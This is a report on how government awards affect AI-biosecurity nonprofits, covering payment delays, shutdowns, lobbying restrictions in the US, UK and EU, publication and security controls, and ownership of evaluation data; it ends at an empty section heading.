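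The 30 days come from the government's template, but the two weeks for approval are an assumption. The *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* sets no deadline for approving a claim and says the department isn't liable for losses caused by late payment. If approval took six weeks, the nonprofit would spend £68,000 before it received anything. The department may refuse to pay a claim that is late or lacks the right documents. A nonprofit that borrowed to fill the gap would probably have to pay the interest from other money, because the template seems to exclude interest from the costs a grant can cover.

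A nonprofit replacing a foundation's funding has to cover the £49,000 from reserves or general support, so it needs some of the money it has lost in order to use the government grant. A departing foundation could help by leaving a small reserve for this, which would support a much larger amount of publicly funded work.

The nonprofit can also ask for an advance before it signs the grant agreement, which has to record any such payment. AISI may make one payment before the work starts in exceptional cases. An advance of £50,000 would cover the whole gap in the example.

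American terms can put less strain on a nonprofit's cash flow. Federal rules generally let a grantee with sound financial controls draw money shortly before it needs to spend it. If the agency reimburses costs instead, it should normally pay within 30 days of a proper request. Under a contract, an agency usually has 30 days to pay a proper invoice and owes interest if it pays late, but the interest is small and doesn't help a nonprofit meet payroll while it waits.

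### What a shutdown adds

When Congress fails to pass spending laws in time, federal agencies without other money must stop most of their work. They send many contracting staff home, so they sign few new awards and may stop processing invoices. A nonprofit with a funded contract can sometimes keep working, but only if it doesn't need decisions, data or access from officials who are away.

The federal shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days. A nonprofit spending $30,000 a month on federal work would have needed another $43,000 of its own money if its payments had stopped for that long. It might have needed more, because agencies had a backlog to clear when they reopened.

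A shutdown doesn't block every award, though. SecureBio's first CAISI order is dated 17 October, during that shutdown. The most likely explanation is that NIST had money left from an earlier year, though neither NIST nor SecureBio has said so.

Another shutdown could come soon, because the stopgap law that froze the new federal grant rules until 11 December 2026 probably also funds agencies only until that date.

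### Comparing this with a foundation

Foundations can move faster because fewer people have to agree, usually just two at Coefficient Giving. They can also pay up front, which removes the cash-flow problem. However, the large biosecurity funders don't seem to publish how long they take from first conversation to payment, so it's unclear how much faster they are.

Private money can also be slow. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund asked for biosecurity proposals late one year and seems to have named the winners at least six months later, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The CAISI purchase took about as long. Formal competitions take time whoever runs them, and foundations are fastest when they fund a group they already know.

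Some government contracts have the advantage of lasting several years. The winners of the EU tender have three years of work, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, while the OpenAI Foundation's much larger grant to SecureBio came with a one-year plan. Waiting nine or ten months is tolerable for three years of income, but it would make little sense for a ten-month Challenge Fund project, where even the promised 12-week wait for a decision is more than a quarter of the project's length. Philanthropic grants can last as long as government contracts, as Open Philanthropy's three years of general support for SecureBio did. A long government agreement also doesn't guarantee continued work, since CAISI's agreements could last five years without producing another order.

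A foundation that wants to leave without causing layoffs would need to give a lot of notice. A nonprofit that replaced its grant with a contract like the EU's might wait nearly ten months for the award and another two or three for the first payment. A year's notice would barely cover that wait, even if a suitable tender opened as soon as the foundation announced its departure.

A nonprofit can't control when a tender opens. A group that missed the EU's August 2025 deadline may not see a similar tender until the current contracts end, around the beginning of 2029.

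## What may a government-funded nonprofit still say to lawmakers?

A nonprofit that wins a government award can usually keep lobbying, but it has to pay for it with other money. American and British rules both limit how the nonprofit can spend public money but mostly leave it free to spend donors' gifts as it likes. This may mean little more than extra bookkeeping for a group with plenty of private income, but a group that has lost its main foundation funder may still be allowed to lobby and have almost no money to do it with.

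### What a US grant can pay for

The main American rule, section 200.450 of the federal cost rules in the eCFR, lists costs that a nonprofit can't charge to a federal award. These include the costs of supporting a candidate or party and of any attempt to influence the introduction, passage or amendment of a federal or state bill, whether by talking to legislators or by urging the public to write to them. Background work, such as attending hearings or analysing a bill, also counts if the nonprofit knowingly does it to prepare for lobbying.

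If SecureBio had a federal grant to test AI models and its director asked Senator Schiff's staff to add biology tests to the MONITOR Act, donors would have to cover the time the director spent on the request. Donors would also have to cover any dues SecureBio paid to an association whose main purpose is lobbying.

Testimony is exempt only if it is technical and factual, relates directly to the funded work, and answers a documented request from a legislator, a committee or their staff. The information must also be readily obtainable, so a nonprofit can't bill the grant for new research that a senator requests. The nonprofit can charge travel to the grant only for a regularly scheduled congressional hearing, after a written request from the committee's chair or its senior minority member. A scientist who phones a committee to offer her results doesn't meet these conditions. If a staffer phones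 her instead, a follow-up email from the staffer would document the request.

A second exemption, for nonpartisan analysis, is probably more useful to policy researchers. It is one of several that the cost rule borrows from tax law. Under the tax regulations, such an analysis may take a position on a bill if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view, and doesn't urge them to contact legislators. A grant for policy research could therefore pay for a report concluding that Congress should make DNA screening compulsory, but not for a campaign to pass such a bill.

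Technical advice that legislators request is also exempt. But the tax regulations require a written request from a committee or another legislative body, so advice to a single member may not qualify under this exception.

The rule allows some lobbying against state bills that would seriously impair a grantee's authority to do the funded work. If a state legislature considered banning genetic sequencing of wastewater, a nonprofit with a federal grant for that sequencing could probably use grant money to oppose the ban. The rule has no such exception for federal bills.

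Grantees can contact the executive branch much more freely. The cost rule bars only "improper" influence, which means pressing an official to decide on something other than the merits. A grantee could argue to Commerce Department officials that a proposed testing rule is too weak, but it could charge the meeting to a grant only if the meeting related to the funded project. Money from individual agencies can carry stricter limits. The health department's yearly spending law, which covers BARDA and the CDC, has long barred recipients from using the money to influence state regulations and executive orders as well as bills.

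An employee doesn't need to keep special time logs of her lobbying in any month when it takes up no more than 25% of her paid hours, or about 40 hours in a full-time job. This exemption doesn't apply if the nonprofit has materially misstated its costs in the past five years. Even with the exemption, the nonprofit can't charge the lobbying hours to the government.

### How contracts differ

The equivalent rule for contracts, the FAR's *31.205-22 Lobbying and political activity costs*, bars most of the same spending and has nearly the same exception for testimony. It also covers local bills, and it has no exception for nonpartisan analysis and no relief from keeping records. A contractor can still charge for analysing a bill if the analysis isn't part of a lobbying effort, but the contractor has less protection if an auditor disagrees about the purpose.

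This stricter rule mostly affects companies. The FAR applies the grant cost rules to most nonprofits' contracts, but large contract-research institutes on an exempt list, including Battelle, RAND and SRI International, follow the commercial rule instead. A small nonprofit such as SecureBio would therefore normally have slightly more room than Battelle to publish policy analysis with government money.

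Some agencies add their own exceptions. Under the Energy Department's *970.3102-522 Lobbying and political activity costs*, a contractor may charge the government for factual or scientific advice that members of Congress request on proposed legislation, even if the request was oral. The rule is part of the department's terms for running its national laboratories, so it would help Battelle's laboratory staff more than any AI-biosecurity nonprofit.

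Fixed-price contracts leave a nonprofit the most freedom to lobby. The cost rules can affect how the two sides calculate the price, but once the nonprofit has delivered the work, it keeps any surplus and may spend it on lobbying. NIST bought CAISI's biological evaluations as a commercial service, so SecureBio's $331,800 order probably has a fixed price. If SecureBio did the work for $300,000, it could spend the other $31,800 on lobbying Congress to require such tests. That is a small sum, but a cost-reimbursement grant would provide no money for lobbying.

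### The Byrd Amendment and the Lobbying Disclosure Act

The Byrd Amendment, which Congress passed in 1989, is one of two statutes that add to the cost rules. It bars a recipient from using appropriated money to influence an agency or Congress over a particular federal contract, grant, loan or cooperative agreement. For awards above $100,000, the recipient must certify that it hasn't done so and disclose any outside lobbyist it paid from other funds to help win the award. Each violation carries a penalty of $10,000 to $100,000, before adjustment for inflation.

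Ordinary bidding is allowed. A nonprofit may discuss its technical abilities with an agency before a competition, pay experts to help write its proposal, and give Congress or the agency any information they specifically ask for.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 goes further than the other rules by barring 501(c)(4) groups that lobby from receiving federal grants, awards or loans, even if private donors pay for all the lobbying. Congress removed contracts from this ban in 1996. Under the act, lobbying includes contacts with Congress about bills and with senior executive officials about regulations and programmes. It excludes public testimony to a committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information.

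The ban on federal grants to 501(c)(4) organizations that lobby doesn't apply to SecureBio, which is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It does matter to Blueprint Biosecurity, which has a 501(c)(4) arm. Even if that arm lobbies, Blueprint's charity can take federal grants, provided the two are legally separate and keep their money apart.

| US rule | What it restricts | Testimony and requested advice | May private money pay for the lobbying? |
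|---|---|---|---|
| Grant cost rule | Charging an award for election work or for lobbying on federal and state bills | Allowed on conditions; nonpartisan analysis is also allowed | Yes |
| FAR cost rule | The same, plus local bills | Testimony allowed on conditions; no exception for nonpartisan analysis | Yes |
| Byrd Amendment | Using federal money to lobby for a particular award | Allowed if an agency or Congress specifically asks for the information | Yes, but the recipient must disclose outside lobbyists |
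| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Federal grants, awards and loans to 501(c)(4) groups that lobby | Doesn't count as lobbying if it meets the act's definitions | No, not if the group wants a grant |

### How much a charity may spend on lobbying

American charities also face a limit on lobbying whether or not they take government money. By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, and the law doesn't define "substantial". A charity can choose a numerical limit instead by filing a short form, a choice tax lawyers call the 501(h) election.

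The numerical limit depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable work each year. It may spend 20% of the first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that, and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. For a charity that spends $4 million, this comes to $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $125,000, or $350,000. The charity may spend no more than a quarter of its limit, here $87,500, on asking the public to contact legislators.

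Suppose all $4 million came from private donors, and government awards then replace $3.5 million of it. The charity does the same work at the same cost, so its lobbying limit doesn't change. But it can pay for lobbying only from the $500,000 that still comes from donors.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable spending | $4 million | $4 million |
| Government money | None | $3.5 million |
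| Private money | $4 million | $500,000 |
| Lobbying limit | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Limit as a share of private money | 9% | 70% |

In practice the charity could spend much less than $350,000 on lobbying, because the same $500,000 must also cover other expenses. If the awards were federal grants that left donors to cover about 13 cents of overhead for every federal dollar, as can happen at the default 15% rate, that overhead would use up roughly $457,000. The charity would have about $43,000 left, an eighth of its legal limit, before it set anything aside for fundraising or reserves.

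Whether the charity can lobby with its remaining gifts also depends on their terms. A private foundation pays a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, but a charity may lobby with a foundation's general support. If the last $500,000 were a restricted grant for outbreak detection, the charity couldn't use any of it to lobby. A departing foundation that wanted to preserve its grantee's ability to lobby Congress would do better to leave a small amount of general support than a larger project grant.

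### What the Constitution protects

The US government doesn't have to pay for anyone's lobbying. The Supreme Court said so in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), a case about whether donations for lobbying should be tax-deductible. The harder cases are about conditions an agency attaches to money it has chosen to give.

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned federal grants for family planning. The health department had barred funded projects from counselling patients about abortion or advocating it, and required them to keep any such activity physically and financially separate. Doctors and clinics argued that the rules violated their freedom of speech, but the Court upheld them by five votes to four. It reasoned that the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, and that a clinic could still say what it liked outside the funded project. By the same reasoning, an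 agency can pay for a study of DNA screening and refuse to pay for a campaign about it.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) set a limit on this power. Congress had required groups that received federal funding to fight HIV to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected that this would alienate some governments and the people they were trying to help, and would restrict what they could say with private money. The Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to two, holding that Congress may set conditions that define what a programme pays for, but may not use the funding to control a recipient's speech outside the programme. It also rejected the government's suggestion that a group could speak through an affiliate, because a group that professed one belief itself and the opposite through an affiliate would look hypocritical.

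Under this ruling, an agency that funded SecureBio's laboratory work couldn't require SecureBio to oppose compulsory audits of AI models. It probably couldn't forbid SecureBio to use donors' money to argue for those audits either.

Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the 2013 opinion, admitted that it is hard to decide where a programme ends, since the government could define almost any programme to include the condition. For example, an agency might describe a grant's purpose as building public confidence in federal biosecurity policy, and then object that a grantee's criticism undermines the project. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the government may reasonably prefer partners who share its aims. This is a fair point when an agency is choosing a partner to run a public campaign, but it's weaker when the agency needs a laboratory to measure accurately.

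Foreign nonprofits may have no such protection. When the HIV case returned to the Court in 2020, the justices ruled 5–3 that the American groups' legally separate foreign affiliates, operating abroad, had no First Amendment rights. IBBIS in Geneva and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London would probably lack them too if they took US government funding.

Contractors have some protection against retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled for a rubbish haulier in Kansas who said a county had ended his contract because he criticised it. But the ruling left open whether bidders for new work have the same protection. This gap could matter under a basic ordering agreement, because an agency that disliked a supplier's lobbying could stop placing orders, and the supplier would struggle to prove why.

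### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has increased scrutiny of grantees that lobby. On 28 August 2025 the President signed a memorandum directing the Attorney General to investigate whether recipients were illegally using federal grants for lobbying, and to report within 180 days, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Improper Use of Federal Grants* (2025). The White House said the existing ban needed enforcing so that grantees couldn't use taxpayers' money to lobby for more government funding. The report was due in February 2026, but the results don't appear to be public.

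The memorandum didn't change what the law allows. The memorandum covers only grants, but *Presidential Memorandum Focuses on Lobbying by Federal Contractors and Grantees* (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the Byrd Amendment, which the memorandum cites, also covers contracts and loans. Lawyers mostly responded by telling clients to get their records in order. *"Byrd" Is the Word for Federal Grantees* (Borden, Brown and DeLacy, 2025) advised grantees to consider whether their policies and procedures could show that they had complied.

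An investigation can discourage lawful lobbying even if it finds nothing wrong. In his memorandum, the President complained of grants with "highly political overtones", and ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Grantee Political Activity and Lobbying Placed Under the Microscope* warned of more attention to grantees that lobby or do politically controversial work. A small nonprofit that lobbied entirely with private money would probably win a dispute with an auditor, but it would have to use the same money to pay for lawyers and staff time.

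OMB's proposed grant rules of May 2026 would make larger changes. They would narrow the lobbying costs that a recipient can charge to a grant, according to Venable (2026). LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit aged-care providers, reports that they would also bar recipients from using federal funds for certain issue advocacy and public messaging. Such a rule could hurt a policy institute a lot, depending on how OMB's final text treats nonpartisan analysis, but would probably have less effect on a laboratory that publishes test results.

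These restrictions concern federal money. EducationCounsel's *Overview FAQs of OMBs Proposed Regulations on Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) concludes that OMB's proposal generally applies only to conduct that the government funds. It contrasts this with a separate proposal from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, that would also restrict what recipients do outside their federal programmes. The GSA proposal covers subjects such as diversity policies and immigration, so it wouldn't directly limit lobbying on biosecurity, but it suggests that the administration is willing to test the limit the Supreme Court set in 2013.

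Part of OMB's own proposal may also test it. The text in the Federal Register (2026) would require an organisation that passes grant money to others to ensure that those recipients don't do anything that could significantly damage the reputation of the awarding agency or the federal government. If a recipient did, the organisation would have to consult the agency about ending the award. OMB's explanation doesn't limit this duty to actions that the grant pays for.

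Suppose a university led a federally funded screening project and passed some of the money to SecureDNA. If SecureDNA then published a privately funded report on the government's failure to regulate DNA sales, the university might feel obliged to raise it with the agency. SecureDNA could argue that the 2013 ruling protects the report. But the complaint would come from the university, which might prefer a quieter partner next time.

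OMB's reading of that ruling is also questionable. A footnote in the Federal Register notice cites the case as holding that a party that objects to a grant's limits should generally decline the money. The Court did state that general rule, but it ruled against the government because the condition went too far.

OMB had planned to finish the rules by 1 October 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Senate negotiators added a temporary block on the rules to the stopgap spending bill, as Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reported in August. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief. Those margins suggest that the block wasn't a serious obstacle for either party, though most members were presumably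 voting to keep the government open.

The block ends on 11 December, and none of the proposed funding bills contained a renewal when a letter-writing campaign published *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. The block also may not stop agencies from acting on their own. AIBS reports that some are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies, although the National Science Foundation dropped the provisions in its draft that were based only on OMB's plan. It is unclear whether any agency has adopted the lobbying limits.

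### Britain and the European Union

Britain tried a much broader ban in 2016. The Cabinet Office wrote a clause for all new and renewed government grants that barred recipients from spending the money on any attempt to influence Parliament, government, political parties, laws, regulations, contracts or further grants. Local Government Lawyer's *Cabinet Office issues guidance on 'anti-lobbying' clause and grant agreements* quotes the minister, Matthew Hancock, calling such spending "the farce of government lobbying government". Grantees could still campaign with money they had raised privately. A body funded entirely by the government was supposed to look for another source, and ministers would consider dropping or softening the clause only if it couldn't find one.

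Taken literally, the clause could have stopped a publicly funded scientist from telling a minister what her research implied. Researchers and charities objected, and the government paused it that April, before it was due to take effect in May. New grant standards replaced it in December.

The current *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* allows far more. A grantee may use the grant to pay for giving evidence to a parliamentary select committee if the evidence relates to the grant's purpose. It may respond to a relevant public consultation, but can't spend the grant on persuading others to respond. It may also give ministers independent, evidence-based policy advice that fits the grant's objectives. Optional terms for research grants also let grantees publicise results, share them with Parliament, and write proposals for future research grants. Allowing these proposals relaxes the ban on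 using a grant to petition for more funding.

The template still bans "paid for lobbying", which it defines as any use of the grant, not only hiring lobbyists, to influence Parliament, government, legislation or regulation, unless that is directly relevant to the grant's intended outcomes. This ban overlaps with the permission to give policy advice. The template resolves the conflict in the grantee's favour, because its list of banned costs doesn't override its list of permitted ones.

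If the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had a government grant to study DNA screening, it could probably use the grant to pay for giving evidence to a committee inquiry and responding to a consultation on making screening compulsory. It would have to use other money to ask MPs to vote for a bill. A careful applicant would get its policy work written into the grant's objectives before signing, because many of the permissions depend on those objectives.

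*Grant Agreements*, the Cabinet Office's guidance for officials, updated in September 2026, lets grantees use private money for whatever they like, "except where the activity could cause reputational damage to the Government". This exception could be very wide, because a convincing donor-funded report showing that ministers had ignored a gap in DNA screening would damage the government's reputation.

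The same guidance also cites the Civil Society Covenant, a July 2025 agreement in which the government recognised charities' freedom to campaign and to hold it to account. Grantees can report terms that seem inconsistent with the Covenant to a Cabinet Office mailbox, and officials are supposed to follow up. The guidance is advice to departments, not a term of any grant, so a nonprofit should check its own agreement for a clause about reputation. UK AISI's contracts, such as SaferAI's, have separate terms.

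The EU generally lets recipients lobby with their own money, though groups that lobby its institutions are expected to join a public register and disclose their funding. In 2024, the European Commission issued guidance warning that using grants to fund detailed plans to lobby particular EU institutions or their members could harm the Union's reputation. FAR.AI's consortium has a service contract rather than a grant, so conflicts of interest are probably the bigger concern. The Commission might reasonably want to know if a member campaigned for stricter enforcement of the AI Act while helping the AI Office decide what counts as a serious risk.

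### Do publicly funded nonprofits lobby less?

The research gives little support to the prediction that government-funded nonprofits lobby less than the law allows, either because they fear losing their funding or because their staff are busy delivering what the government ordered. Government funding might instead lead them to lobby more, since an organisation that depends on public money has more reason to care about public decisions.

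The best-known study, *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* by Mark Chaves, Laura Stephens and Joseph Galaskiewicz (2004), used a national survey of more than 1,200 religious congregations and repeated surveys of nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul. After accounting for other differences between the organisations, the researchers found that those with government money were about as politically active as the rest, or more so. The repeated surveys are the stronger evidence because they let the researchers compare an organisation's funding with its later activity.

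Jiahuan Lu's meta-analysis, *Fear the Government?* (2018), found a small positive link between government funding and advocacy. This doesn't prove that the money causes advocacy, because organisations that are good at talking to officials may win more grants, and larger organisations tend to both receive more government funding and do more advocacy.

Most of this research also focuses more on how much nonprofits advocate than on what they advocate for. Jennifer Mosley found in 2012 that government funding led homelessness charities in Chicago to concentrate much of their advocacy on protecting that funding and their relationships with officials. A charity like that would look very active in a survey. If SecureBio stopped arguing for compulsory DNA screening and started arguing for a bigger CAISI budget, the amount of its lobbying wouldn't change, but the foundations that used to support it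 might see the switch as a loss.

Most of the organisations in these studies were congregations or local service providers, which can often draw on members and volunteers to contact politicians, whereas a technical nonprofit working on AI biosecurity pays specialists to do it. The studies also predate the 2025 memorandum, so they can't show how grantees behave when the Attorney General is looking into their lobbying.

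Some charities stay silent because they misunderstand the law. Jeffrey Berry and David Arons, in *A Voice for Nonprofits* (2003), found that many American charity directors didn't know how much lobbying the law allowed them, and that charities that had made the 501(h) election were more active in politics. The charities that made the election may have been the ones that already wanted to lobby. Still, the form is short and free to file, so a charity about to take its first federal grant has little reason to keep the vaguer test.

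## Who controls the results?

Even if a nonprofit is allowed to lobby with donors' money, it may not be free to use its own findings, because the agency that paid for the research can restrict who sees them. The terms of American awards range from full freedom to publish to complete secrecy.

| Level of control | Main source of the rule | What a small nonprofit has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive | Follow export-control and other laws, and otherwise publish as it likes |
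| Notice before publication | Terms of the individual award | Show the agency a draft and wait for the review period to end |
| Prior approval | Defence contract clause 252.204-7000 | Get written permission before telling anyone outside the organisation |
| Controlled unclassified information | Title 32, part 2002 of the federal regulations; defence clause 252.204-7012 | Secure its computers, limit sharing and report breaches |
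| Classification | Title 32, part 117, the industrial security rules | Get a facility clearance and use only cleared staff for the secret work |

### Open publication

American policy favours openness by default, at least for basic science. President Reagan signed the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189) in 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American research. The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over such research, the agency has to classify it. Otherwise, it can't restrict how researchers conduct or report the work unless a statute allows it. A 2010 Pentagon memo restated this policy for defence research, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

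The directive protects nonprofits less than it seems to. Research doesn't count as fundamental if it comes with limits on dissemination or on access by foreign nationals, according to Stanford's guidance for its researchers. A nonprofit can therefore lose the protection by signing a contract with such a limit. The directive also refers only to "colleges, universities, and laboratories". SecureBio's sequencing laboratory probably qualifies, but NTI | bio's policy work probably doesn't.

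Control over the results also depends on the award's purpose. DTRA's grants for fundamental research should leave a nonprofit fairly free to publish. A test that CAISI orders to inform its own decisions looks more like product development, which the directive doesn't cover.

### Notice and prior approval

Some awards require only that researchers talk to the agency before they publish. An Army Research Laboratory clause requires them to "confer and consult" before releasing information. Louisiana Tech (2019) includes that clause in a checklist of terms that could make a project lose its status as fundamental research. Universities commonly accept a review of 30 to 60 days if the sponsor may only look for its own confidential information or for inventions to patent. Such a review delays a paper but doesn't let the sponsor block it.

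A prior-approval requirement lets the sponsor block publication. The best-known American example is *Disclosure of Information* (2016), clause 252.204-7000 of DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It bars contractors from releasing unclassified information about the contract, or any related programme, to anyone outside their organisation. The ban doesn't apply if the information is already public, if the contracting officer approves the release in writing, or if the project involves no protected defence information and the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research.

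A contractor must ask for approval at least 10 business days before the planned release and explain what it wants to release, in what form and why. The clause sets no deadline for an answer, so a slow official could hold up a paper indefinitely. A subcontractor must send its request through the prime contractor.

The ban also covers private disclosures. If SecureBio had a contract with this clause, it would need approval before describing its findings in a grant application to Coefficient Giving.

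The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), a memo issued in July under the Defense Department's new name, requires contracting officers to include the clause whenever a contractor will receive or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". That could cover most work on AI and pathogens. COGR, an association of research universities, reports an older review of 138 university awards with restrictive terms, which found 105 proposed limits on publication, 47 of them this clause. The review looked only at restrictive awards, so it doesn't show how common the clause was, but NSDD-189 clearly hadn't kept such terms out of university research.

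### Controlled unclassified information

The Department of War memo defines controlled unclassified information (CUI) as unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The definition includes information that a contractor creates for the government, so a nonprofit can produce CUI without ever receiving a government file. An agency isn't allowed to label a report CUI just because the report is embarrassing, but a nonprofit that suspected this would have to dispute the label with the agency funding its work.

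A defence contractor that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) has to meet the cybersecurity standard NIST SP 800-171. It must report a cyber incident within 72 hours, hand over any malicious software it isolates, and give the Pentagon access to the affected equipment on request. A nonprofit that kept donors' projects on the same computers might have to give access to those projects too, so a separate system for defence work would be safer.

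A small nonprofit can, for now, avoid most of the estimated $105,000 cost of an outside security assessment. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its certification scheme, which would have made these assessments much more common from November, and told contracting officers to remove the requirements for them from new and existing contracts. An agency may still ask a contractor to assess itself, and the nonprofit still has to pay for the security measures.

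### Classified work

A nonprofit that needs access to classified information for a contract must get a facility clearance, which covers the organisation as well as its premises. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the nonprofit for a specific need, which favours institutes such as Battelle that already have clearances. The nonprofit must appoint a security officer, its most senior managers need personal clearances, and its board has to formally exclude any uncleared directors from classified matters. The government doesn't charge for the clearance. If staff can read classified material at a government site, the nonprofit may not need its own secure room.

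Changes in leadership can then become a security matter. The operator of Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, must normally give 15 days' notice and get written approval before it replaces certain key staff. It must also notify the security office if any of them are connected with its facility clearance. A small nonprofit would probably have a simpler contract, but it would still have to report a new director.

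Secrecy obligations can also outlast the job. A scientist who has had access to the most sensitive intelligence must still submit any writing that might draw on it to the government for review. This is a heavy commitment for someone whose main work is explaining biological risk to the public.

*Building AI surge capacity* (2025), by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that current hiring and clearance procedures can't bring in outside AI experts, many of whom work at nonprofits, quickly enough in a national-security crisis.

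A nonprofit can do unclassified work for CAISI and never learn what the government concluded from it. NIST says the CAISI team's tasks include running and interpreting chemical and biological evaluations to understand their effect on national security. Its advertisement for someone to lead such evaluations, copied on the job board Weekday, required a top-secret clearance and immediate access to classified intelligence. For example, SecureBio could write the test questions, and a cleared official could then combine the scores with intelligence that SecureBio isn't allowed to see.

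### Limits on foreign staff and funders

Publication limits can create problems for foreign staff even when nothing is classified. They can stop a project from counting as fundamental research, and export-control law may then apply to it. Under that law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export to her country and require a licence, unless she has a green card. An agency can also restrict some controlled unclassified information to American citizens. A nonprofit that recruits internationally might have to keep some of its best people off a project.

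Classified US work has stricter rules. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get access, and only organisations set up under US law can hold a facility clearance. That rules out foreign nonprofits such as IBBIS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Britain's security vetting usually requires several years of residence, which would exclude many recent arrivals.

Foreign income can also complicate a clearance. The standard US questionnaire on foreign influence has long asked whether an organisation gets at least 5% of its revenue from a single foreign source, or at least 30% from foreign sources altogether. A nonprofit with an annual income of $2 million would exceed the 5% threshold with a British contract worth $120,000 a year. It could still get the clearance, but officials might require safeguards first. Most large donors to AI biosecurity are American, so the problem is more likely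 to affect nonprofits that replace their donations with European government money.

British grants can restrict a nonprofit's choice of donors even when secrecy isn't an issue. Under the *Model Grant Funding Agreement*, a department can stop a grant or demand repayment if the recipient takes money from a funder whose activities the department thinks are likely to bring the department or the project into disrepute. DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard terms for UK AISI's Alignment Project, softens this slightly by requiring the department to act reasonably. A donor that also paid for a harsh campaign against the government's AI policy might still put the government grants of every nonprofit it funds at risk.

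### Who owns the data and the tests?

The US government normally gets unlimited rights in data that a contractor first produces under a contract, according to FAR's *Unlimited rights data* (2026). The standard FAR clause, 52.227-14, also lets the contractor publish the data unless the contract provides otherwise. This arrangement works well for an ordinary study but badly for a secret test, because the government could give the questions to a rival supplier or put them online, and the nonprofit couldn't stop it.

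An agency that wants more control can use another FAR clause, 52.227-17, which lets it limit the release of data and take the copyright. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, goes further in the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Contractor's release, publication, and use of data* (2010), which lets its contracting officers restrict a contractor's use of the data in undefined "appropriate cases". They may also require the contractor to assign the copyright to the government or someone else. Researchers normally don't need permission to claim copyright in journal articles, according to FAR's *Copyrighted works* (2026), but a separate limit on releasing the data could still prevent an article's publication.

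It is unclear which of these terms apply to SecureBio's CAISI order. NIST's public notice includes no terms on ownership or publication, so any would be in the request for quotations, its amendments or the order itself. NIST bought the work as a commercial service, and federal buyers of commercial products usually accept the rights that other customers get. That default would suit SecureBio if it licensed an existing benchmark to CAISI, but it is less clear how it would apply to a benchmark that CAISI paid SecureBio to create.

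The type of product matters as much as the contract clause. NIST's draft requirements, reproduced by BidNet Direct, included sets of questions and answers, red teaming and uplift studies. A question set loses much of its value once published, but an uplift study is more useful if other scientists can read its methods and main result. A contract with the same terms for both would probably handle one of them badly.

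The European Commission's tender keeps the new evaluation tools private to the Commission. The Commission's standard service contract gives the EU ownership of new results and a licence to use anything the contractor already owned. If the AI Office used those terms, SecureBio would still own its Virology Capabilities Test, while the EU would own the custom evaluations that SecureBio is building. It could be unclear who owns questions adapted from the test, so SecureBio would need to list what it owned before the contract began.

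The terms of UK AISI's contracts with Deloitte, FutureHouse, Imperial and SaferAI don't appear to be public. The British government's short standard contract has usually given the buyer ownership of new work, but UK AISI may have used different terms.

UK AISI's grant terms are better for recipients. The DSIT agreement leaves ownership with the grantee but gives the department a permanent, worldwide licence to use, publish and sell the material in support of other projects. A nonprofit that wrote a private benchmark with such a grant would own it, but the department could legally publish the questions.

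That agreement also omits a limit found in the government's general template, which licenses only material related to the funded work. As drafted, the licence covers everything the grantee produces during the funding period. Another definition in the agreement treats unrelated work as the grantee's own, so the department would probably lose a dispute over a benchmark that donors had paid for. A careful applicant would still ask the department to add the template's limit.

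If a British department holds a copy of a private test, people can also request it under freedom-of-information law, and the agreement lets the department alone decide whether to release it. Exemptions for security or commercial interests would probably protect the questions.

### What the institutes have published

The institutes have published some biological results, mostly as summaries. In May 2024, UK AISI released results for five models tested on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. It identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers could see that some matched people with doctorates but couldn't tell which. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which named the models and included a section on biology. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described trends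 in chemistry and biology across many models.

CAISI has published reports on only a few of its evaluations. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40, some of them on unreleased models (The Machine Herald, 2026). One of the most detailed public reports, on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, dealt mainly with performance, security and censorship. CAISI doesn't seem to have published a full list of the other evaluations, so we can't tell how many covered biology. Some of the secrecy probably protects the companies, which share confidential information about models they haven't released.

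Neither CAISI nor SecureBio has published anything that identifies what the $331,800 order produced. The EU AI Office doesn't appear to have released any results from its CBRN contract either, though that work began only this year.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

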